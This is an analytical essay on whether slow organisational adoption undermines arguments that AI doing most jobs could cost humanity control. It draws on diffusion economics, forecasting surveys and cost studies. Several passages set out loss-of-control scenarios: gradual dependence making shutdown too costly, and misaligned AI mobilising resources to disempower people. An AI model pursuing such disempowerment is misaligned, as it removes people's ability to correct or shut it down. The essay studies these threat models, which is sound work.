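# Slow adoption as an objection to arguments that begin "once AI can do most jobs"

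## The argument and the objection

Several arguments that humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI) start by supposing that AI systems become able to do most of the work that people now do. They conclude that people would come to depend on those systems so heavily that switching them off would do too much harm. A common reply is that AI systems may be able to do a job long before anyone uses them for it, because firms, hospitals and ministries have usually taken decades to adopt a major technology.

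How convincing people find that reply affects what they want governments to do. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasts and risks at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, said in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that people who want AI to move faster tend to think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear a catastrophe, she said, expect an upheaval lasting perhaps five years, one year or less, and would like to stretch it to about ten. Much of the disagreement over policy is therefore about how fast things will go if nobody intervenes.

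### A sample argument

A typical argument of this kind has three steps:

1. Once AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, organisations will hand it most jobs.
2. Once AI does most jobs, people can no longer take control back.
3. If AI's aims then differ from people's, the result could be permanent loss of control or human extinction.

Each step is a conditional, a statement of the form "if (or once) A happens, B follows", where A is called the antecedent and B the consequent. Someone can assert a conditional without asserting its antecedent. An engineer can warn that the valley will flood if the dam breaks while believing that the dam is sound. Similarly, a person can accept step 1 and believe that AI will never be able to do most jobs, or not before 2100. Accepting a conditional argument, one built from such statements, therefore doesn't commit anyone to a view about when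 AI will reach that point.

The steps also form a chain, because the consequent of step 1 (AI has most jobs) is the antecedent of step 2. If organisations keep most of the work in human hands, step 2 may be true but would not apply. Step 3 adds a condition about aims, which slow adoption affects only indirectly, by giving researchers more time to work on it.

Published versions contain all three steps, though seldom in one place. The plainest case of step 1 is in Qureshi (2026), *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. Qureshi writes that cash machines did not put every bank teller out of work because tellers had other tasks to move to. He then imagines a cash machine that could also manage the bank's IT systems, contribute to its strategy and give customers financial advice, mostly unaided and for less than human staff cost. In that case it is "not clear why the bank would keep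 humans employed at all". Qureshi extends the example to a system that does equivalent work for technology firms, research laboratories, newspapers and the US government. He relies on cost alone to get from what the machine can do to what the bank does with it. The objection is that this leaves out the years the bank might need to rebuild itself around the machine.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes the closest match to step 2. AI systems start by composing emails and handling administration. Once they set the pace, everyone needs more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again and come to depend on the systems for their livelihoods, so shutting the systems down would do more and more harm. A government that pulled AI out of its armed forces would endanger the country. All this happens through a series of small,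 apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money, without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outcome without assuming that AI systems coordinate to seek power. The pressure to keep up also supports step 1, since it gives organisations a reason to hand over work they would rather have kept.

As for step 3, Qureshi thinks AI systems would have a better chance of mobilising the resources to disempower people if people had already put them in crucial economic roles. (Qureshi adds that AI could be catastrophic without wide automation, a complication for both sides.)

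Cotra's version shifts the emphasis from jobs to decisions. In *What we're doing here*, a post on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, she thinks ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions, which she calls an "obsolescence regime". This is not quite the same as AI doing most jobs, since large numbers of people could still cook, nurse and lay bricks while AI ran the companies and ministries. The sample argument uses the phrase "most jobs" because that is how people usually put it, but a count of jobs may be a poor measure of who is in control.

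### Where the objection bites

The objection is to step 1. Its proponents can grant, at least for the sake of argument, that AI will soon be able to do most jobs, but they deny that organisations will hand those jobs over to AI soon afterwards.

The word "once" in step 1 can be read in two ways. On a loose reading, the step claims only that the handover comes sooner or later. On a strict reading, it comes shortly after the ability does. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes able to do most jobs in 2032. If organisations then need five years to adopt it, AI holds most jobs in 2037; if they need forty, in 2072. Both dates fit the loose reading, but only a date like 2037 fits the strict one. Evidence of slow adoption can therefore refute the strict reading without refuting the loose one. To refute the loose reading, an objector has to show, for example, that some obstacle would be permanent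 or that people would use the intervening decades to change course.

People who raise the objection also tend to run three considerations together, and it pays to separate them.

Organisations are slow to adopt new tools. Managers have to learn what a tool is good for, staff have to change their habits, and regulators want evidence. Much of the knowledge in any organisation is also unwritten, so a newcomer, human or machine, has to learn it on the job.

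Complementary investment is spending on whatever else must change before a firm can benefit from a technology, such as buildings, software, training and work routines. The need for it can delay adoption even when all of a firm's managers are enthusiastic, because the firm may still have to wait for a new building.

Another argument for slow adoption comes from history. Electricity and computing took decades to spread. Economists call them general-purpose technologies because most industries use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. AI looks like another general-purpose technology, so it should take decades to spread too.

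Any one of these reasons for slow adoption can fail while the others hold. AI that writes software and trains staff might shrink the complementary investment a firm needs without speeding up its committees. A new company with no old routines to unlearn escapes much of the organisational drag, but the hospitals it hopes to sell to still face it. The historical record differs from the other reasons because it supplies no mechanism. It supports an inference from past cases to a new one, which is only as good as the likeness between them. If slow committees and missing investment caused the old delays, and capable AI removed both, the record would no longer be a guide to how quickly AI will be adopted.

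Appeals to history have settled little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra traced the disagreement to the different periods each side looks at. People who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the leading economies grew by about 2% a year and the arrival of electricity, radio, television and computers caused no visible jump in the growth rate. Those who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth accelerated from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. Each side also has an explanation for the other's mistake. The slow side says that every generation has enthusiasts who expect a revolution, and that they have always been wrong. The fast side replies that sceptics assume bottlenecks by reflex, and that the ones they name turn out, on inspection, to be no reason for growth to stay near 2%. Cotra says she leans towards the fast side, but her diagnosis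 seems right, because citing the record in either direction doesn't explain why AI belongs with one set of cases rather than the other.

### From invention to diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the objection its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its large economic and social effects will arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

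Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on distinguishing four things that people lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy as adoption rises, and for a sufficiently disruptive technology it may require new laws, new social norms and differently structured firms. Step 1 of the sample argument moves from what AI can do, near the start of this sequence, to AI in most jobs, at the end. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that there are speed limits at every stage in between.

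A tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example of such a limit in medicine. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had used information that would not exist when doctors needed the prediction. Hospitals had good reason to hesitate, even though the method worked and the product existed.

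Narayanan and Kapoor think this sort of trouble is widespread. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, including predictions of criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most still used decades-old techniques, chiefly simple regression. More complex machine learning was rare, and they found no use of transformers, the design underlying modern language models. This is decent evidence of long delay in areas where mistakes harm people and regulators pay attention, but much weaker evidence of delay in work such as bookkeeping or writing advertising copy.

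For ordinary work, the essay gives other reasons for slow adoption. A company can release software to the whole world overnight, but people need time to change their workflows and learn where the product goes wrong. Much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit, so developers may have to learn by trial and error in each sector, or even each firm, and firms may not want to share the necessary data. Where mistakes could do serious harm, the trials are slow. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because safety restricted how far developers could scale up each round. The essay's main historical example is the economist Paul David's study of electrification, in which the productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear.

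Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim is that AI's effects on the economy would be slow even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast, because the feedback loop between building applications and spreading them limits the pace. If they are right, no benchmark result could refute the objection by itself. The objection then depends entirely on this loop staying slow even when AI could do much of the building and spreading. The essay's examples all come from a world where people did that work.

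The essay also makes an argument that does not depend on delay. When a machine makes a task cheap, the task loses value, and people move to work that machines do not yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. The jobs covered by "most jobs" therefore keep changing. Their prediction is also an objection to step 2, because an economy full of human supervisors has not obviously lost its means of taking control back.

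The essay acknowledges gaps in what it covers. It excludes military AI, the area in which *Superintelligence Strategy* makes withdrawal look most dangerous. It does not try to predict what follows the world of advanced AI that it describes. It also presents its picture as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. A reader could accept that median and still see a one-in-five chance of something much faster, which is a high probability when the risk is extinction.

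### Bottlenecks that people can remove

By late 2026 the position had shifted, at least in emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it transforms society. Their two-by-two chart sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect. They argue that many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities. Defenders of existing professions and institutions take only the bottlenecks seriously. People in the neglected quadrant take both seriously, and the three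 have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work in it.

Their medical example changes how the objection should be read. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics answer that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree about trials, but where others end the analysis there, they go on to ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by computer simulation or under reformed regulators.

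The length of an adoption delay is partly a policy choice, and some of the people who describe the delay most carefully would like to shorten it where that is safe. Anyone who projects a forty-year delay is assuming that reformers mostly fail or that AI gives them little help.

In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He also denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The two claims are compatible, but the exception is a large one because many who make the sample argument expect such a discontinuity.

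### Rapid adoption as a separate premise

A related debate over jobs shows how much step 1 takes for granted. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts forecasters into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour within roughly a decade. Their forecast needs three premises: AI systems become able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers prefer them and lay off large numbers of people, and too few new jobs appear to replace those lost.

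Capability and adoption are separate entries on that list, and each needs its own evidence. The alarmed camp cites price as evidence for adoption, since AI systems work around the clock and need no health insurance, while top lawyers bill more than $1,000 an hour. But Tawil also lists obstacles that would persist in the short term even on the alarmed view. Someone has to direct the systems and check their output, especially in law, medicine and finance. Licensing rules protect some professions, robotics lags, and customers prefer a human being in certain roles. Therapists, judges, construction workers and food service workers look safe for the immediate future. The patient camp describes gaps in capability, reliability and adoption. The adoption gap could outlast the other two, because a firm might have access to a capable and dependable system and still need years to reorganise around it.

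The premise about new jobs matters less to arguments about loss of control than to arguments about unemployment. If AI ran the power grid, the banks and the army, full employment in new occupations would not restore people's ability to shut it down, unless those jobs gave them that power.

People often confuse capability with adoption without noticing. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York whose moderator asked whether there would more likely than not be artificial general intelligence by 2030, which he defined as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists said yes. Asked later whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, eight of the ten said create. The two answers could both be right if adoption were very slow, or if AI led to a lot of new work that only people could or would do. But when Cotra pressed some of the panellists,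 they made neither argument and instead backed away from the definition. One defence was that we more or less have such AI already. Those panellists, at least, had a weak notion of what AI "can do" rather than a belief in slow adoption.

That is why the meaning of the antecedent has to come first for anyone judging the objection. The questions, in order, are these:

1. What exactly must AI be able to do before the antecedent of step 1 is true?
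2. How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take to spread, counting from what starting point to what finish?
3. What caused those delays?
4. How far has AI itself spread, and how heavily do its adopters use it?
5. Which of the old causes of delay would still operate if AI could do most jobs, including the job of installing AI?
6. Does loss of control require AI in most jobs at all, or would a few important ones be enough?
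7. If the handover is slow but still comes, does the argument need a date?

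## Stating exactly what AI "can do"

A claims handler at a car insurer reads the report of a crash, checks what the policy covers, looks at the photographs, chases the garage for an estimate, judges whether the story holds together, decides how much to pay, and deals with the customer who wanted more. Someone who says that AI can do this job might mean any of four things:

1. It passes tests of the job's tasks.
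2. It does the whole job once somebody has set it up.
3. It does the whole job for less than the handler costs, with the set-up counted.
4. It is doing the job already, at most insurers.

"AI can do most jobs" is ambiguous in the same way, and the readings further down the list leave less room for an adoption lag.

### One job, four claims

Suppose researchers give an AI system 1,000 closed insurance claims and it picks the correct payment more often than the insurer's staff did. The result is real, but the test leaves out work that a handler had already done on those claims, such as noticing a missing photograph or ringing the garage to ask why the estimate doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar complaint about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they argue that the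 exam overemphasizes subject knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and underemphasizes practical skills that are hard to test by computer. A higher score on the same exam would not answer this objection, because the exam would still underemphasize those skills. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) gets closer to real work by having workers rate AI on tasks from their own jobs, but it still measures individual tasks.

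After a pass of this kind, AI might take over claims handling in two years or never. Some of the wait has nothing to do with adoption. Insurers that reject a system because it mishandles one phone call in five are waiting for a better system, as was any hospital that rejected the sepsis tool. Counting those years as adoption lag makes organisations look slower than they are.

Now suppose engineers connect a system to the insurer's records and phone lines and give it authority to pay. For a year it handles claims from first call to final payment as well as the staff do. Any delay after that is a delay in adoption, and it may be long, because every other insurer needs its own connections, a regulator may want a human signature on each refusal, and the system may cost more than the staff.

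Once the AI system is also cheaper, an insurer that keeps its claims handlers loses money every year, and a rival that replaces them can charge less. Laws, employment contracts and managers' disbelief can still delay the change.

If "AI can handle claims" means that most insurers already use it to do so, then adoption has already happened. Step 1 of the sample argument becomes "once AI has most jobs, organisations will have given it most jobs", which is true but uninformative.

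### A survey that rules adoption out

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team tested the wording of questions on people who said aloud what they thought the questions meant.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round of the survey, which gave respondents two definitions. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions included instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

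These definitions are close to the claim about lower cost, although neither mentions the expense of setting up a system. Neither depends on whether the system is used. A respondent who expects insurers to keep their handlers for thirty years after a cheaper machine exists should give the same date as one who expects insurers to dismiss them within a week.

The dates below are the years by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance. The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The dates for that round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

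| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both questions are about feasibility. The dates 2042 and 2098 are both researchers' estimates of when machines will be able to do the work, so the last column does not show how long they expect adoption to take. On the face of it there should hardly be a gap, since a machine that can do every task of a claims handler can presumably handle claims. Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising and don't know what explains it. They point out that people who answered the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps people who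 picture a particular surgeon think of parts of the job that they would overlook when reading the words "every task".

Smaller changes of wording matter too. The 50% date for every task was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named a year and asked for the probability. So even specialists told to ignore adoption do not have a settled idea of what "can do" covers, and anyone who quotes one of these dates to support the sample argument needs to say which question produced it.

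The dates are outdated as forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that AI experts had expected less progress than occurred, and that professional-grade forecasters were even further off. The latest AI Impacts survey also had a response rate of only about 10%, and it probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

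### Who pays for the set-up

Whether a machine is cheaper than a person depends on how much work there is for it to do. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They searched US government descriptions of about 1,000 occupations and found 420 tasks that a vision system might take over, such as inspecting goods for defects. They asked people who knew each task how accurate the work had to be. They then estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years, and compared it with what firms pay people to do the task.

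"Beyond AI Exposure" opens with the example of a bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled makes up about 6% of their duties, so a camera that did this would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or roughly $14,000 a year. The engineering for a full vision system costs $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year in upkeep, so it is cheaper for the bakers to keep checking the ingredients themselves.

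Most firms were in the bakery's position. Only 23% of the pay for vision tasks in US businesses outside farming went to tasks that were worth automating at the prices of the time. Svanberg and colleagues found that the share would rise to 49% with a bare-bones system that had free data, free computing and a small engineering team costing $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year. It would reach 88% if a single system could do a given task for the entire US economy, with all the users sharing the cost. The technology's abilities are much the same in all three cases. On the cost reading, then, AI "could do" between 23% and 88% of this work, depending on how much the system costs and whether firms can share it.

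The pace of change was just as sensitive to how quickly system costs fell. If costs halved every year, machines would have the advantage in half of vision tasks by 2026. If costs fell by 10% a year, machines would still have the advantage in fewer than half of those tasks in 2042.

The 23% figure doesn't support the objection, because it doesn't carry over to AI that can do whole jobs. The same arithmetic applied to the claims handler shows why. Suppose a handler costs the insurer $80,000 a year, or $400,000 over five years. Leaving out data, computing and interest, the full system costs about $2.98 million over the same period. If it only judges photographs of dented doors, and that is 6% of the job, the insurer needs 125 handlers for the system to pay for itself. If it does the entire job, eight are enough. At the bare-bones price, the numbers are 33 and two.

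| What the system does | Handlers needed, full cost | Handlers needed, bare-bones cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% of the job | 125 | 33 |
| The whole job | 8 | 2 |

A system that does the whole job might cost more to install than one that looks at photographs, which would raise the figures in the lower row. But vision systems stayed out of small firms largely because each one did so little. At the bakery, checking accounts for only $14,000 of nearly $250,000 in wages.

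Svanberg and colleagues considered general-purpose models that need no tailoring to each firm, but doubted that these would entirely replace specialised systems. This was partly because they expected progress in such models to slow and partly because firms keep their data private. The point about private data still seems right for an insurer whose rules of thumb exist only in its staff's heads. Given Todd's tally, I would put less weight on the expected slowdown.

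A follow-up from the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raises a different difficulty. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let firms choose how much of a task to automate. Each further step towards perfect accuracy costs more than the last, so at some point the extra accuracy costs more than the labour it saves. The cheapest arrangement is then often to let AI do part of the task and keep people for the rest, even where full automation is possible. For single firms, about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating, mostly in part. (Li and colleagues used a different model from the 2024 paper, so the drop from 23% is not a trend.)

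At the insurer, that might mean AI settles every claim for a cracked windscreen while a few people handle contested injury claims. Li and colleagues think such arrangements will often be permanent. If so, AI could end up doing most of the work while people still hold most of the job titles. Step 1 would then have come true if we count decisions, but not if we count jobs. Their result weakens when many firms share a system, because each firm pays little for accuracy and only a small share of the work is left to people.

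Published measures of what AI "could" affect also differ in whether they include cost. Svanberg and colleagues complain that most measures of "AI exposure" ignore it. Under the scoring rules in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), however, a task can score highly only if cost, reliability, fit with the workflow and conditions in the country all support moving the work away from people. Two studies can therefore report very different exposure for claims handling even if they assume the same machine capabilities.

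### Alexander's diffusion gap

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the move from ability to use a quantity in its own right. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The diffusion gap is the time from that point until AI actually does half of them. It covers releasing the system, spreading it through society, getting past regulators, and training it for particular uses. The June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten gives these odds:

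| Chance | AGI arrives by | Diffusion gap is shorter than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2027 | 3 years |
| 50% | 2034 | 10 years |
| 75% | 2045 | no figure |

Alexander leaves the last cell empty on the ground that, by then, other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

This is much better than "once AI can do most jobs" because it defines when the gap starts and ends. The gap starts roughly when AI can do the whole job once someone has set it up, regardless of cost. Suppose AI can handle claims in 2030, becomes cheaper than staff in 2033 and does half of all claims handling in 2038. Applied to this one job, Alexander's method gives a gap of eight years, whereas counting from when AI becomes cheaper gives five.

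The two percentages also allow the diffusion gap to be negative. Suppose AI can do 60% of knowledge-work jobs in 2029 and 90% in 2034, and employers always take exactly five years to hand over a job once AI can do it. In 2034, AI already does 60% of these jobs. The gap is negative because AI passed the halfway mark before AGI arrived. A short gap in Alexander's sense is therefore compatible with fairly slow adoption, if AI's abilities improve gradually.

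Even with a careful definition, readers confused what AI can do with what it is used for. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader replied that if AGI came by 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered to bet on it. Several others pointed out that this ignored the gap between AI being able to do the work and being used to do it.

### Whether anyone could know in advance

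Narayanan and Kapoor think careless wording is only part of the problem. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* discusses a definition of AGI that OpenAI adopted in 2018, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They accept that such systems would matter enormously. But they argue that whether AI outperforms people at most work is "a property of the state of the world". It depends at least as much on supporting inventions, and on how far people choose to build AI into their institutions, as on the AI itself. It is therefore a category error to test a system in a laboratory to find out whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

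Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes running large experiments on people. Society should not let AI run such experiments on its own, and they say it won't, so AI cannot do the job however clever it becomes. They also argue that nobody will know whether AI could in theory automate real work until it has spread everywhere, because no simulation captures how messy the world is. On this view, people could tell that they had built AGI only by looking back, unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, who knew at once that they had succeeded.

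If that is right, step 1 has a serious problem, because nobody could identify the moment when AI "can do most jobs" until AI was doing them.

I think the medical researcher example shows an AI that lacks permission, not one that lacks ability. In ordinary speech, "can" means something like "would succeed if allowed". A newly qualified surgeon can operate before any hospital hires her, and still could if the government banned surgery. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat capability as belonging to the system when they separate it from power elsewhere in the essay. They could fairly reply that they mean the capacity to solve specified tasks, and that nobody can fully specify a job. But then the problem with saying AI "can do" a job is the practical difficulty of describing the job, rather than a category error.

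Permission matters to step 1. If only a person may legally refuse a claim, AI will not take over that part of the handler's job. But the law is then a cause of delay. It belongs with the other causes, where people can ask how long it will last, and including it in the meaning of "can" hides it.

The claim that nobody can know what AI can do until it is widely adopted is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern effects on the world, a system's inner workings, or behaviour in controlled settings. Effects come too late to be a warning, inner workings are hard to observe, and developers can train systems to beat controlled tests without making them useful. These categories leave out workplace trials, which test a system on real work before it is widely adopted. For example, an insurer can send a random tenth of new claims to an AI system with authority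 to pay, send the rest to staff, and compare overpayments, complaints and lost court cases a year later.

Trials in a sample of occupations would be enough. Suppose researchers drew 100 occupations at random, weighted by the number of people in each, and ran a fair trial in every one. If AI did the whole job in 70 of them, the true share of jobs it could do would probably be between about 60% and 80%. That would be good evidence that AI could do most jobs, even if people still did almost all of them.

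Trials miss some problems. The firms that volunteer are likely to have tidy records. Fraudsters will study an insurer's AI much harder once it handles every claim than when it handles a tenth, and if all insurers buy the same system, they will all make the same mistakes at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people would learn about failures like these only from wide use. Trials also take time, so the results would describe last year's model. Still, the defensible claim is much weaker than theirs. Laboratory tests can't settle whether AI can do most jobs, but trials mostly could if someone ran them, though with less warning than one would like.

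### When the jobs change

Narayanan and Kapoor also call people "a moving target", referring to their earlier point that workers move on to other tasks once a machine makes their current one cheap. A system that outperforms people at most of the work done in 2026 may therefore not outperform them at most of the work done in 2036.

One answer is to specify exactly what AI must be able to do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel that used such a definition. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, performing at 2025 levels, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the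 median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The same definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A system that handled claims very well at $400,000 a year, against $80,000 for a person, would meet the definition, but no sensible insurer would buy it. Anyone who used that milestone as the antecedent of step 1 would have to expect a lag in adoption, at least until the price came down.

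Freezing the baseline makes the forecast possible to score, but it doesn't answer the economic point. If claims handlers all become advisers who help customers avoid accidents, AI's ability to do their old job very well does little to support the sample argument. One reader of Alexander's post pointed out that if AI takes over 90% of knowledge work and total output grows more than tenfold, the remaining 10% is at least as large as the whole used to be.

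That calculation, like the moving-target argument generally, holds only if AI remains unable to do the last tenth as that tenth grows. People kept ahead of earlier machines because a machine built for one job, such as a loom, could not learn another, such as bookkeeping. If AI could learn to advise on accidents as fast as a former claims handler could, the handler would gain nothing by moving to that work, except perhaps some customers who prefer a person. So new work keeps people ahead of AI only as long as they learn it faster or more cheaply than AI does. I see no reason to assume that people will always have this advantage, or that they will lose it as soon as AI can do the jobs of 2025.

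### Naming the milestone

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggested in 2026 that people drop the term AGI. She thinks the term pointed in a useful direction when AI was far from meeting any definition of it. Today's systems are in what she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of definitions, meeting some and falling well short of others, partly because AI is superb at some things and poor at others. An October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), supports her view. The survey defined AGI in terms of a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 22.3% of respondents said that it already existed, 19.4% put it three to five years away, and 3.9% thought it could never exist.

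Even careful organisations can describe the same forecast differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says one group of forecasters predicted when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply", seemingly including physical work. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same group's prediction is about AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, with no mention of cost. The median date is 2030 in both. An AI that can only explain how to fit a bathroom might meet the second description, but the first seems to require a machine that can fit one for less than a plumber charges.

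Toner advises anyone who expects a sudden change to name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. She gives four examples. Fully automated AI research might make AI capabilities grow explosively. AI as adaptable as people might cause massive and irrecoverable job losses. AI that no longer needed people to supply its energy or chips could dispense with humanity. If AI became conscious, that would change how people ought to treat it.

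For step 1, adaptability is the most useful of these because it provides a mechanism, whereas "most jobs" only gives a quantity. An adaptable system could join the insurer as a new employee does, learn the unwritten rules in a few months, and move with the handlers to whatever work they did next. That would cut the cost of setting it up and answer the moving-target argument.

Defenders of step 1 still face a trade-off in defining "can do". If it means passing tests, everyone can tell when the antecedent is close to being met, but the objection succeeds, because insurers may have good reason to wait for decades. Defenders can avoid the objection by strengthening the antecedent to say that AI does most jobs for less than people do, at ordinary firms, after counting the costs of installation, legal risk and disruption. Organisations would then hand over the jobs, since they would have no sensible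 reason left to keep them. But this makes step 1 nearly true by definition, and it gives hardly any warning, because its condition is met only as the last obstacles to adoption disappear. The dispute also remains, because an objector who used to say that adoption would take forty years can now say that the antecedent is forty years away.

The argument avoids this problem if it starts from a condition that people could check beforehand and that leaves the conclusion open to dispute. For instance, it could claim that once AI has done the whole job in fair trials across most occupations, at a quoted price that includes set-up and is below the cost of staff, organisations will hand it most jobs within ten years. That could turn out to be false. An insurer might read the trial results and accept the price, but keep its claims handlers until they retired. How likely that is depends on how long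 firms in general usually take to adopt a technology after it has proved worthwhile somewhere.

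## Measuring how long past technologies took to spread

Firms rarely all adopt a worthwhile technology at the same time. Some adopt it within months, others wait to see how it works for their neighbours, and a few never adopt it. Economists measuring how long a technology took to spread therefore have to describe the whole pattern of adoption, usually with a curve.

### A curve with three numbers

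The standard curve comes from a crop. Hybrid corn is maize grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred strains, and it yields about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, collected the share of corn acreage that farmers in 31 American states planted with hybrid seed each year. Nearly everywhere the share traced a stretched S, rising slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again near the end. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each state:

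P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of acreage under hybrid seed in year t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. The speed of the spread is b, and a sets when it starts by shifting the whole curve earlier or later. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural starting date. Griliches dated the start to when a state reached 10% of its ceiling, because by then seed companies were selling good hybrids in quantity.

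The formula makes each year's growth proportional both to the share that has already switched and to the share that has yet to switch. Griliches offered it as a summary of the data, a little more sophisticated than an average, and not as a law.

The formula can be rearranged as ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt to find how long adoption takes. The left side is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, at 10% of the ceiling and ln 9, or about +2.2, at 90%. The right side grows by b every year, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/b years. That is 4.4 years when b is 1.0 and 8.8 years when b is 0.5.

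| State | Start | Speed (b) | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Pennsylvania | 1939 | 0.48 | 95% | 9.2 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

The raw figures for Iowa are just as striking. Hybrids covered 6% of the state's corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940.

The ceiling, the level at which adoption stops rising, matters as much as the speed, because "most jobs" is a claim about the ceiling. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, farmers stopped at 30 to 60% of their acreage because hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. AI could similarly spread through the insurance industry in five years and then stop at a third of the work. Ceilings can also rise when the technology improves, as Griliches expected would happen with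 better hybrids.

### Faster where the gain was larger

Iowa's farmers switched to hybrid corn twice as fast as Alabama's, partly because they had more to gain. Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, so farmers on rich land gained more bushels per acre, and those with large farms gained them on more acres. The yield before hybrids and the acres of corn per farm accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed between states. In one version of Griliches's estimate, doubling the earlier yield went with a speed nearly 60% higher. A large gain is also easier to see, since a farmer comparing two strips of a field needs fewer seasons to notice a difference of ten bushels than a difference of two.

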